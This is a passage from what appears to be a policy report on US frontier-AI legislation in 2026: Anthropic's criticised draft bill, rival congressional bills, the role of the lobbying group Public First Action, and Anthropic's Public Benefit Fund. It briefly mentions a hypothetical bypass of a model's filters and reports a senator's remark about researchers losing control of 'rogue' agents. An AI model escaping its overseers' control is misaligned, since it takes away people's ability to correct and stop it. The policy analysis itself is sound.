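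The differences matter when, as in the earlier case, an evaluator finds an easy way around a model's filters after the model has gone on sale. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay on sale while the Commerce Department tried to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have needed approval before selling it. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have had a chance to find the weakness before the company's own staff used the model. If they missed it, the commerce secretary could still order an emergency halt, provided the danger was serious and immediate.

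Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the draft a translation of Anthropic's framework into legislative language. Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices, and it did not contain everything the company wanted. Cimino also said the preemption language was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would revise it.

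Cimino's description is fair in one respect, because the framework had listed court approval of every remedy as an option. But Anthropic chose this cautious option over stronger ones in its draft. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, thought the company was more afraid of a government that enforced rules against Anthropic than of one that could not enforce them against anyone. The supply chain designation gave that fear some basis, but Anthropic was still asking Congress for weaker enforcement than Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed. Hashim's examples of critics include Alex Bores, the candidate on whom the Public First network had spent the most.

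### Whether Public First Action influenced the bills

The position of Public First Action's leaders is clearest in a letter to the Senate dated 16 September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the other nonprofit that Brad Carson leads, signed it along with Encode AI, Public Citizen and many others. The groups asked for, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond federal law (ARI, 2026). The revised FRONTIER Act falls short on the first of these. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three, although government staff would do the testing.

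The strongest argument that the campaign had some effect is that Congress's proposals moved away from preemption, which Public First Action had opposed throughout. In July the leading bipartisan bill would still have overridden state laws on frontier models, but by December none of the three proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

But Congress had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws before the group existed, and much else happened between July and December. The organisations behind the September letter cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and warnings from whistleblowers. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings as reasons for urgency, and Schiff wrote about researchers losing control of "rogue" agents. Hashim also credited these events with changing the politics of AI. These events explain the bills more directly than the advertisements do, since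 most of the advertisements did not discuss frontier safety.

None of these accounts contains evidence that Public First Action's advertising or lobbying changed a provision. But politicians seldom credit an advertising campaign, and private meetings with legislators leave little record. Lobbying reports covering October to December are not due until 20 January 2027, and they will name the bills discussed but not what the lobbyists asked for.

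The one personal connection is that Maloy worked as Chris Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and won his seat after he resigned in 2023. She might well have listened to him about AI, but she already had a reason of her own, because the White House had blocked her state's legislators when they tried to regulate it.

Export controls, another of the group's causes, also gained attention in December. Members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about any diversion. The Senate Banking Committee was due to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December. The hearings may help Ricketts and other supporters of tighter controls, but they came about because of the scandal at Nvidia.

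### Political giving after the midterms

Anthropic set a new limit on political spending in October. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic promised that the fund's Anthropic equity would not pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad.

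That promise is broader than the condition on the gifts to Public First Action, which allowed lobbying. It is also needed because Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not campaign for candidates and may lobby only within limits, but a limited liability company does not face those restrictions.

The promise does not cover the rest of Anthropic's money. The company could give Public First Action another $20 million from its revenue, and its employees could keep giving their own money to super PACs. The fund may also make large donations to traditional nonprofits, some of which lobby. Even if those nonprofits could not spend the fund's money on lobbying, the donations might free up other money for lobbying, as Anthropic's gifts might have done at Public First Action.

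Transformer's reporting suggests that AI money in the 2028 presidential election will far exceed what the networks spent in the midterms. Politicians in both parties are already preparing for that election. Trahan has urged Democrats to deliver AI safeguards before then, while Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.
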